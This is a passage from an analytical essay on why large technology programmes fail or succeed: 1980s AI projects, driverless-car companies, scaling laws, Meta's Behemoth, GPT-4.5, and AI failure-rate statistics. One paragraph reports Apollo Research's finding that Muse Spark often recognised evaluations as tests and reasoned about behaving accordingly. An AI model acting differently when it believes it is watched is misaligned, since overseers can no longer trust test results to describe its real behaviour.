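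Neither sponsor escalated its commitment very far, which counts against the view that bad governance was the main problem. DARPA stopped the ALV after about four years. Foreign evaluators urged MITI to keep ICOT going, in what Shapiro called "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia" of sympathetic academics. MITI agreed to a follow-on project that cost about 5 per cent as much as the original, and then closed ICOT.

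All four explanations leave out the simpler possibility that the technical approach was wrong. Both programmes relied heavily on people writing down knowledge as rules. The systems that eventually worked best learned from large amounts of data instead, and neither the data nor the computing power they needed was available in the 1980s. Better management might have saved money, but it probably would not have produced a thinking machine by 1993.

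### Were the people and tools worth the money?

Defenders of both programmes say the money paid for training and for tools that later proved useful. Bibel, who admitted sympathising with the Japanese project from the start, judged it an "outstanding success" as science but estimated its economic impact at close to zero. He thought the project should be judged by comparing the world with it to the world without it. By that test, he put its scientific achievements first, especially the use of a single logical language for both the machines and their software, but he also counted the hundreds of young researchers who had learned advanced computing and Japan's new standing among foreign scientists. Three decades later, *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) also credited the project with training a generation of researchers in fields that Japan had previously neglected, and with many results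 in parallel computing.

Japan's Fifth Generation project did train people. About thirty of its researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, according to Uchida, and more than 2,100 people had downloaded ICOT's free software by the end of 1994. But even if the project produced a thousand experts, it cost more than $400,000 for each of them, and Japan could have sent them all abroad to do doctorates for less. The engineers would also have learned something had they stayed at the companies that lent them. Training is a stronger defence of the project if the research was also valuable, but most of that research concerned a style of programming that few people went on to use.

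There is a stronger case for Strategic Computing. It funded speech recognition research at Carnegie Mellon University, where by 1988 a program could recognise about a thousand words from speakers it had not been trained on. It also helped pay for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors, though the company that made it went bankrupt in 1994. The Navy's Pacific headquarters began using programs for planning ship movements. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, US forces used a tool called DART to plan the transport of troops and equipment, and DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI. That is the funder's own estimate, and DART drew on planning research from several programmes, so Strategic Computing was only partly responsible for it.

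Research on driving also survived. DARPA had funded Navlab, a series of experimental vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. In 1995 one of them steered itself for about 98 per cent of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its passengers worked the accelerator and brakes. Some of the people and methods from this work contributed to the driverless cars that companies and universities have built since 2004.

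The useful results came mostly from projects that did not depend on the rest of the programme. Speech researchers did not have to wait for the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and chip designers could use the shared manufacturing service for almost any project. DARPA could probably have got many of these results through ordinary research grants, although it is less certain that Congress would have funded those grants without the promise of self-driving tanks.

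### Can a big project build AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed the general record of government AI work in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He said governments fail when they start "a great big project to try to build something", but "When they fund long-term research it works."

Yudkowsky compared building a mind to building a star. We know a star is hard to build because we know how much hydrogen it takes, but nobody knew how to build a mind, so nobody could tell whether it was difficult or merely confusing. He thought the solution was to find very good researchers and let them work without having to justify themselves in a report every two years, and that adding more people or computers would not be enough.

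The 1980s give this some support. DARPA's unified plan disappointed, while much of the longer-term research it funded did well. But Yudkowsky's distinction is hard to apply to the Fifth Generation, which was both a big project to build something and a decade of research funding. People can call it a big project if they think it failed, or research funding if they think it succeeded. Unless we can classify a programme before seeing its results, the rule will fit almost any outcome.

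Chris Hallquist, a blogger, replied in 2013 with *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. He was puzzled that Yudkowsky thought a small organisation like MIRI might beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. Hallquist agreed that doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed of progress, but thought people give individual geniuses too much credit. Einstein's equation came decades before the atom bomb, which required more basic science and then a project of more than 100,000 people. Scientists also increasingly share Nobel prizes, and single-author papers have become rare.

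The Manhattan Project is a good counterexample to the claim that large government projects always fail. One commenter on the post added the American and Soviet space programmes. Yudkowsky could answer that physicists already understood the main principles of bombs and rockets, much as they understand stars, but nobody had comparable principles for a mind. Hallquist's examples show that large groups can finish something once its principles are known, but they are less helpful for working out how to find those principles.

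Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, partly agreed with Hallquist. He suspected that the easiest route to general AI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem" and build a "Kludge AI" without deep philosophical insight. He argued that evolution had produced human intelligence in a similar way, by combining specialised parts with general learning methods and a lot of computation. He didn't expect Google's attempt to work at the time, but thought Google, China, the US National Security Agency or even Goldman Sachs might succeed with the resources available in 35 years. He worried that such a system would be very unlikely to be safe, but still hoped that a small group with unusual philosophical skill might build general AI first.

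By 2026 Muehlhauser's main prediction looked the best of the three. Large companies had built the most capable AI systems using general learning methods and enormous amounts of computing power. That much computing power became useful once developers had methods that kept improving as they used more of it. Google was among the leaders, far sooner than Muehlhauser expected. Hallquist was right that large organisations would have the advantage, and no small group of philosophers overtook them.

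Yudkowsky gave too little weight to computing power, but he was right about governments, since none of the leading systems came from a state project to build one. Long-term funding also produced results. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives public money, began supporting Geoffrey Hinton's group on neural networks in 2004, when most AI researchers had little interest in them. Small teams still supplied some of the crucial ideas. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, although they worked at Google and used its computers.

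## Driverless cars: one goal, several large budgets, different results

In the 2010s several companies each spent billions of dollars trying to build a car that could carry passengers without a driver. They hired from the same university laboratories, used similar sensors and tested on American roads at the same time. These similarities make them easier to compare than Google Wave and a payroll system, although a handful of companies is a small sample. Most of them gave up between 2020 and 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now sells hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week.

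### From a desert race to promises of a million cars

DARPA, which had paid for the Autonomous Land Vehicle in the 1980s, tried again in 2004 with a prize instead of a contract. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best of the fifteen finalists covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a course of similar length, and in 2007 six finished a 60-mile course through a mock town with moving traffic. Google hired leading members of the winning Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and began its own project in 2009.

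Progress had been so quick that company leaders expected more of it:

| Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service in one city in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels carrying passengers by 2021 | Ford and its partner closed their developer in 2022 |
| GM, 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
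| Waymo, 2018 | Enough new cars for a million trips a day by about 2022 | About 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |

Running a public service is much harder than completing the 2007 course, which had no pedestrians and required only one good run from each team. A car that made a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles would look flawless in most demonstrations. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate, they would have made 33,300 serious mistakes in three months. Engineers had to make such mistakes thousands of times rarer, and nobody knew how long that would take.

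### Four programmes that stopped

The figures below come mostly from press reports and company filings. Argo's figure is the amount its backers committed, while the others are amounts spent.

| | Money | Staff | Technical approach | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's unit | About $2.5 billion | About 1,200 when sold | Laser scanners, cameras, radar and detailed maps | Sold, December 2020 |
| Argo AI | About $3.6 billion | About 2,000 | Much the same | Closed, October 2022 |
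| Apple's car | Over $10 billion | About 2,000 near the end | Changed several times | Cancelled, February 2024 |
| GM's Cruise | Over $10 billion | About 4,000 at one point | Much the same as Uber's | Lost its funding, December 2024 |

Uber started its driverless car programme in 2015 by hiring about forty people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The car was then travelling at about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop.

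The software changed its classification of her several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it did so, it discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the number of safety operators in each car from two to one. The operator that night had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

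Mathews (2024) writes in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that Uber never regained people's trust. Uber was also trying to become profitable, and in December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to a start-up called Aurora and invested $400 million in the start-up as part of the deal.

Argo AI had no comparable accident. Ford promised it $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen later contributed $2.6 billion in cash and assets. By 2022 Argo was running cars in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel. Its backers still closed it that October. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and turned to developing features that assist a human driver.

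Apple never settled on what to build. According to press reports, the project began in 2014 as an electric car, was cut back to software for other companies' cars, and then became a car with no steering wheel. By January 2024 the plan was for a fairly ordinary electric car with driver assistance, due in 2028. Apple cancelled the project a month later without showing it to the public.

### Cruise's accident and what followed

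In 2016 GM paid $1 billion for Cruise, which then had fewer than fifty staff. Cruise concentrated on the crowded streets of San Francisco and was the first company to charge for driverless rides there.

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. Cruise later explained that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Because of a mapping error, it also failed to register that it was already in the outermost lane. The software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet, and it stopped sooner only because one of its wheel sensors seemed to have failed.

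The Nissan's driver fled, and early news reports blamed the Cruise car. Cruise's managers spent much of the night trying to correct them. At 3.45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. The employees at the briefings planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, one day and ten days after the accident.

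California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then stopped its cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to correct the software. Its founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reports that Cruise later fired nine senior executives and laid off a quarter of its workforce.

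Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 the firm reported that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead officials at the briefings. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that GM was also the firm's client and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false written report to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 to defer prosecution, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

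On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and resources they would still need. Cruise had cost GM $1.3 billion that year and brought in little revenue. GM at least avoided escalation of commitment by ignoring the $10 billion it had already spent. Whether it was right to stop depends on whether anyone can make money from robotaxis.

### Waymo's slow start

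Waymo has had the most money of the four. Court documents showed that Google spent $1.1 billion on the project up to 2015. Since 2020 Waymo has announced funding rounds of $3.2 billion, $2.5 billion, $5.6 billion and $16 billion, a total of $27.3 billion. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced the $16 billion round in February, at a valuation of $126 billion. Outside investors led that round, but Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports that Alphabet was to supply $13 billion of it. Waymo also borrowed $5 billion in October 2026. No published total includes what Alphabet spent between 2016 and 2019.

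Waymo expanded one area at a time, usually starting with a human supervisor in the car, then carrying only its own employees, then gradually admitting the public. It opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. After that it expanded much faster. In July 2026 it was preparing to remove the supervisors from its cars in four more cities (Holt, 2026, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*). Three of those opened to the public at the start of September, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

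By November 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 trips a week, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Hubbard counts about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. People seem to want the service, although ride totals don't show how many passengers come back.

Waymo's efficiency looks less impressive in the same data. From July to September, its cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles in California without a passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Any taxi has to drive empty to its next customer, but Waymo may also have added cars faster than it found riders. Its remote staff helped a car about four times for every hundred rides.

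Waymo almost certainly loses money. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of "Other Bets", a group of smaller businesses that lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million between July and September 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). If Waymo accounted for half of that loss and sold 500,000 rides a week, it lost about $160 per ride. Much of the spending pays for research and new cities, so established cities may do better, but Waymo doesn't publish figures that would show whether they do.

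### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers discarded minor bumps that a human driver wouldn't have reported to the police, which left 64 crashes. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample of crashes was small.

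Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven up to June 2026, while its cars had about three. It publishes the list of crashes so that other people can check it. The main limitation, as Quartz (2026) notes, is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. There is also still little evidence on deaths alone, because at the average American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

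The cars still make mistakes that a careful human wouldn't. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing.

### Tesla's different bet

Tesla relies on cameras and on a neural network trained with video from its customers' cars. It does not use laser scanners or the detailed maps that Waymo prepares for each area, so it should be able to build cars more cheaply and enter new cities sooner. It is still unclear whether cameras alone are safe enough.

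Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each. The fleet there did not appear to be running without supervisors until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By 3 September, Tesla claimed a million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In November, it began selling the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to a limited group of buyers (Digital Journal, 2026, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*).

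On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether the figure included supervised driving. The fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser.

That is faster growth than Waymo had at the same stage, but it is not yet much evidence about safety. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers on the city streets it serves have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about two per 10 million. Even if Tesla's cars had caused no serious injuries, human drivers would match that record by luck about one time in eight over the same distance. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had volunteered its driverless mileage.

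### What separated Waymo from the others

Money accounts for part of the difference, since Uber and Argo had much less than Waymo. But GM and Apple each spent more than $10 billion. By the end of 2024, Waymo had announced $11.3 billion in funding rounds, on top of whatever Google spent before 2020, and was carrying paying passengers in several cities. A lack of money alone therefore doesn't explain why Cruise and Apple failed.

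Patience seems to have mattered more. Google's project ran for eleven years before it offered the public a driverless ride, which is longer than the entire life of Uber's, Argo's or Apple's project. Alphabet could afford to wait, which helped. Its loss at Other Bets between July and September 2026 was about 5 per cent of its operating profit. However, Apple was at least as rich and still gave up. Patience can explain why Waymo survived, but it also keeps bad projects alive, so it can't explain why Waymo's cars worked.

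Waymo, Cruise, Argo and Uber all combined laser scanners, cameras, radar and maps, so their technical approach doesn't explain their different results. It may explain why Apple's result differed from theirs, since Apple's engineers had to start again whenever the company changed its mind about the product. Tesla is the real test of a different method, but its results are too recent to show whether the method matters.

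Safety practice better explains what happened to Uber and Cruise. Uber removed protections that might have saved Elaine Herzberg, and Cruise lost its permits mainly because of how it treated regulators. In 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, giving up some rides, before gradually returning to them. Argo, however, failed despite good safety practice.

Luck is hard to rule out as a reason for the different results at Cruise and Waymo. Cruise's accident began when somebody else's car threw a pedestrian in front of one of its cars. By then, Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles without injuring a pedestrian, and Waymo had driven about 7 million. If such a collision happens once in 10 million miles on average, Cruise had a 39 per cent chance of one and Waymo had a 51 per cent chance. Waymo had no such collision, so it is unknown whether its car would have stayed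 still afterwards or whether its managers would have told officials everything.

Of the four general explanations for failure, bad governance fits Cruise well, since its employees knew about a dangerous fault and left officials to discover it. Weak demand doesn't fit, because both companies found plenty of people willing to ride. Size probably wasn't decisive, as Argo had half of Cruise's staff and closed sooner. The portfolio argument describes the industry best, since many projects were cancelled and one or two may succeed, though those haven't yet earned back what they cost. The failures harmed other people as well as investors, since the cars hit two women who hadn't agreed to take part.

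### When the experts gave up

An early tally by The Information found that 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion on self-driving cars and had earned little or no revenue from them. Assessments became harsher as companies closed. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek published Max Chafkin's article "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". That month Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". When GM withdrew in December 2024, the consultant Richard Bishop told Mathews that the prospect of Cruise adding to GM's profits was "way out there with a lot of uncertainty".

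Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, about three times as many as in all its previous years combined. The headline had therefore proved wrong about the technology within three years. Nothing has yet refuted Farley and Bishop, who were talking about profit. In February 2026, Sacra estimated Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year, which is tiny compared with $100 billion.

After ten years, Google's project had spent a great deal and had no driverless service open to the public. Waymo's later success does not show that sponsors should be more patient, because the programmes that never worked looked much the same after ten years. Picking out Waymo because it succeeded is another case of choosing evidence by its outcome.

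Suppose twenty programmes have produced nothing usable after a decade, and two of them will eventually succeed. If all twenty look equally hopeless, a sponsor can't tell from their records which two to keep. Funding all of them for another five years at $1 billion a year each would cost $100 billion, so each success would have to be worth $50 billion to cover the extra spending. Waymo's investors think it is worth more than that, but they would have needed to pick it out of the twenty or pay for the other nineteen as well.

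Sponsors can do better if they measure progress towards the goal instead of waiting for revenue. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that Uber's test cars were struggling to average 13 miles before a human had to intervene. Waymo had reported about 5,600 miles in California the year before. The companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but a gap that large was a good reason to doubt Uber. The same measure would not have helped a sponsor choose between Cruise and Waymo in 2019, when Cruise reported about 12,200 miles between interventions in California and Waymo reported 13,200.

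## Does building a trained AI model behave like building software?

Before paying to train a large AI model, a developer can train several small ones and estimate quite accurately how much error the large one will make. This ability to forecast some of their progress is probably the best reason to doubt that the record of failed software projects applies to AI companies.

### Learning instead of writing

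A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts the next piece of a text. The program is fairly short, and nearly everything it can do depends on its *parameters*, which are billions of numbers that start out random. In training, a computer gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They then train the model further on examples of good answers and with rewards for solving problems.

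The FAA's contractors had to write hundreds of functions and make them fit together. Nobody at an AI company writes the part of a model that translates French or the part that corrects grammar, so teams don't have to agree on how those parts exchange information. Brooks's law is about adding people to a project, but a developer that wants a better model can spend most of the extra money on chips instead.

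### How scaling laws work

A *scaling law* is a measured regularity linking a model's error to the computing power, data and parameters that went into training it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential ones for language models in 2020. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of *p*, they counted its error on that word as −ln *p*. A confident correct guess therefore adds almost nothing, while a one-in-ten guess adds 2.3. They found that the average error *L* fell as a power of the computing power *C*:

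*L* ∝ *C*^−0.05

Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent.

| Computing power | Modelled error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

An error of 2.3 would fall to about 2.05 with the first tenfold increase, so the model would typically give the right word a 13 per cent chance instead of 10. That is a small improvement for a tenfold increase by most standards, but the improvement was remarkably steady. Some of the trends held while the quantities grew more than ten-million-fold.

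Later work changed how developers spend the computing power. Kaplan's group had recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that the model and its data should grow equally. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat one four times its size that had used about the same computing power. They also used a different formula, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data:

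*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

The constant *E* is the error that would remain however much a developer spent, because text is never completely predictable. As the model's error approaches *E*, each tenfold increase in spending removes a smaller share of the total error.

Recent results from the company Magic fit this pattern. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports how four models performed on code they had not seen. Each model was trained with roughly ten times the computing power of the one before. The error fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194, or by 10, 9 and 4 per cent. The last step also brought the smallest improvement on research papers and maths problems. Three steps are too few to tell whether the error was nearing a lower limit or the largest training run was less than ideal.

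Developers use these laws mainly to forecast results. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If a full run costs $100 million, a trial at that scale costs $10,000, so a developer can afford dozens of them. IBM's managers had no similar way to forecast results for OS/360. If they had built a small part of it first, they would have learned little about the faults that appeared when a thousand people's work was combined.

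But a scaling law describes only one method of training. Magic estimates that it matched a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. A developer can therefore forecast its model's error correctly and still lose to a rival with a better method, much as ordinary processors overtook Japan's Fifth Generation machines.

### What the forecast leaves out

People buy a model for the quality of its answers. Models with lower average error in predicting the next word usually give better answers, but not on every task. One test asks whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this test, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it got nearly every question right. OpenAI could use smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but acknowledged that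 other abilities remained hard to predict. Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not show how many people would pay for them.

Unlike a payroll system, a trained AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a model called Muse Spark shortly before its release in 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model recognised evaluations as evaluations more often than any other model Apollo had seen, and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta found early evidence that this affected a small subset of the tests, but decided that it was no reason to delay the release. A buyer would still have some reason to wonder how well the test results describe the model in ordinary use.

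Training also needs a lot of conventional software to clean the data and keep thousands of chips working in step. When Meta trained an earlier model, Llama 3, on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Because all the chips work on one model, a single failure could stop the whole run. With 32,000 chips and the same failure rate per chip, a run would stop about every hour and a half. Meta automated most of the recovery and kept the system doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time. Spending on computing power therefore creates a coordination problem, but engineers can largely automate the solution, which is harder to do for disagreements between departments.

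### Meta's Behemoth

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, that it was still training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes Behemoth as having nearly two trillion parameters, with 288 billion active at a time. Meta said Behemoth already beat leading rivals on several science and maths tests.

Meta did not publish the cost, but its technical figures allow a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each piece of data, and Meta used more than 30 trillion pieces, for a total of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations a second, so training would have taken about seven weeks. At an assumed $2 to $3 per chip per hour, it would have cost $75 million to $110 million, only slightly more than Google Wave may have cost. This estimate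 excludes staff, experiments and the later stages of training.

Meta's methods for small models only partly carried over to a larger one. Its way of choosing important training settings worked well across model sizes. But for the later stage of training, Meta had to throw away 95 per cent of the larger model's example answers, compared with 50 per cent for smaller models, and rebuild the software that trained the model with rewards.

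Meta did not release Behemoth in the months that followed. Capital Brief, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that Meta had planned internally to release it in April 2025, then in June, then in the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and people inside the company questioned whether it was enough of an advance to release. Nusca (2025) notes in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because of poor internal results. According to Analytics India Magazine, the teams working on Behemoth stopped testing it after Meta then set up a new laboratory. In April 2026, The Next Web (2026) still described the release as repeatedly postponed.

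SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, called Behemoth an "epic fail". It blamed changes to the data and the model's design partway through training, as well as design choices that Meta hadn't tested properly on smaller models. Meta has not confirmed this account. If SemiAnalysis is right, Meta neglected its small trial runs, and Behemoth's failure is only weak evidence about whether such trials work. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the model's error matched the forecast.

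Meta did better than Phoenix's executives by stopping before it released a model it thought was disappointing. It was less candid about the smaller models. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta admitted using specially tuned, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published test scores.

Meta's recovery cost far more than the failed training run. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. It also offered some researchers packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The delays continued for a while. The Decoder reported that the next model, code-named Avocado, had missed its planned mid-March 2026 date after falling short of rivals in internal tests, and that Meta's leaders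 had discussed temporarily licensing Google's model.

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, after spending nine months rebuilding its training system. The company had fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and calculated that the new method could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. It called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the method has to work on each model before the company pays for a larger one. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark was competitive with the leading models but not generally better. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the next step that October.

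Some of the money spent on Behemoth was useful, since Meta had used the model to help train Maverick. But Maverick was among the models whose poor reception led to the reorganisation.

### OpenAI's GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is a more useful case for judging forecasts, because its developers discussed them in public. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had been working for more than 18 months on a model code-named Orion, which it meant to call GPT-5. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and the results of each fell short of its researchers' hopes. The newspaper put the computing cost of a six-month run at around half a billion dollars.

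OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the more modest name of GPT-4.5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not break records on tests. OpenAI's own results compared it with an earlier model, GPT-4o, and with o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason at length before answering:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
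| Short factual questions | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Competition maths | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Advanced science questions | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Repairing real software | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on everything in the table, and answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini. But developers had found another way to use computing power that worked much better for maths and programming.

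In a discussion that OpenAI published that April, members of the team said they had set out two years earlier to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. They thought the model had met that goal in terms of effective computing power. They also said that several mysterious faults during training had come from a single bug in a basic function for adding numbers. One of them guessed that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. Coordination therefore seems to matter most while a method is new, and much less once the developer knows it.

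The price was the main problem for customers. Developers paid $225 for GPT-4.5 to read a million *tokens* (words or parts of words) and write a million more, compared with $12.50 for GPT-4o. In the same month as the discussion, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July, because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5.

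OpenAI seems to have built roughly the model it forecast, but too few people wanted it at that price. Google Wave also attracted too few users. Two well-known disappointments are too few to establish how often large training runs disappoint, and developers rarely publish a full list of their runs.

### Where the 80 and 95 per cent figures come from

Most organisations that use AI build smaller models, or buy access to a large one and fit it into their own work, rather than train a large model themselves. Two widely repeated figures suggest that these projects nearly always fail.

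In a 2024 report published by the research organisation RAND, James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry wrote that "by some estimates" more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND did not measure this rate, though people now cite it as RAND's finding. Iavor Bojinov of Harvard Business School had made nearly the same comparison in Harvard Business Review in 2023, also attributing it to "some estimates". In 2018 the research firm Gartner predicted that 85 per cent of AI projects would produce erroneous results through 2022. None of these figures is a count of failed projects. The comparison with IT also requires a failure rate of about 40 per cent for ordinary projects, and surveys disagree widely about that rate.

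RAND's own evidence came from interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. They mostly blamed failures on leaders who chose the wrong problem or misunderstood what AI could do. RAND acknowledged that few of them were managers, which may have made them more likely to blame management. The interviews help explain how projects fail, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

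The 95 per cent figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a group at MIT that develops technology for connecting AI agents. NANDA reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. Its summary said that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The figure seems to come from the right-hand column of these results:

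| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them into successful use | 40% | 5% |

Only 20 per cent of organisations had piloted a task-specific tool, so the 5 per cent that succeeded were a quarter of those that ran a pilot. The other 80 per cent had not failed, because they had never started a pilot. Four in five organisations that piloted general chatbots went on to use them. If the 5 per cent came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three successes.

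NANDA also set a high standard for success. A task-specific tool had to have a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and NANDA looked for a return about six months after the pilot. It described its figures as only "directionally accurate" because they relied on what individuals said instead of company accounts. NANDA also had an interest in the result, since the report recommended the kind of connected, learning agents it works on. A three-in-four failure rate among pilots would still be high, but a pilot is a cheap way to find out whether something works, and many ought to fail.

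### Estimating AI work

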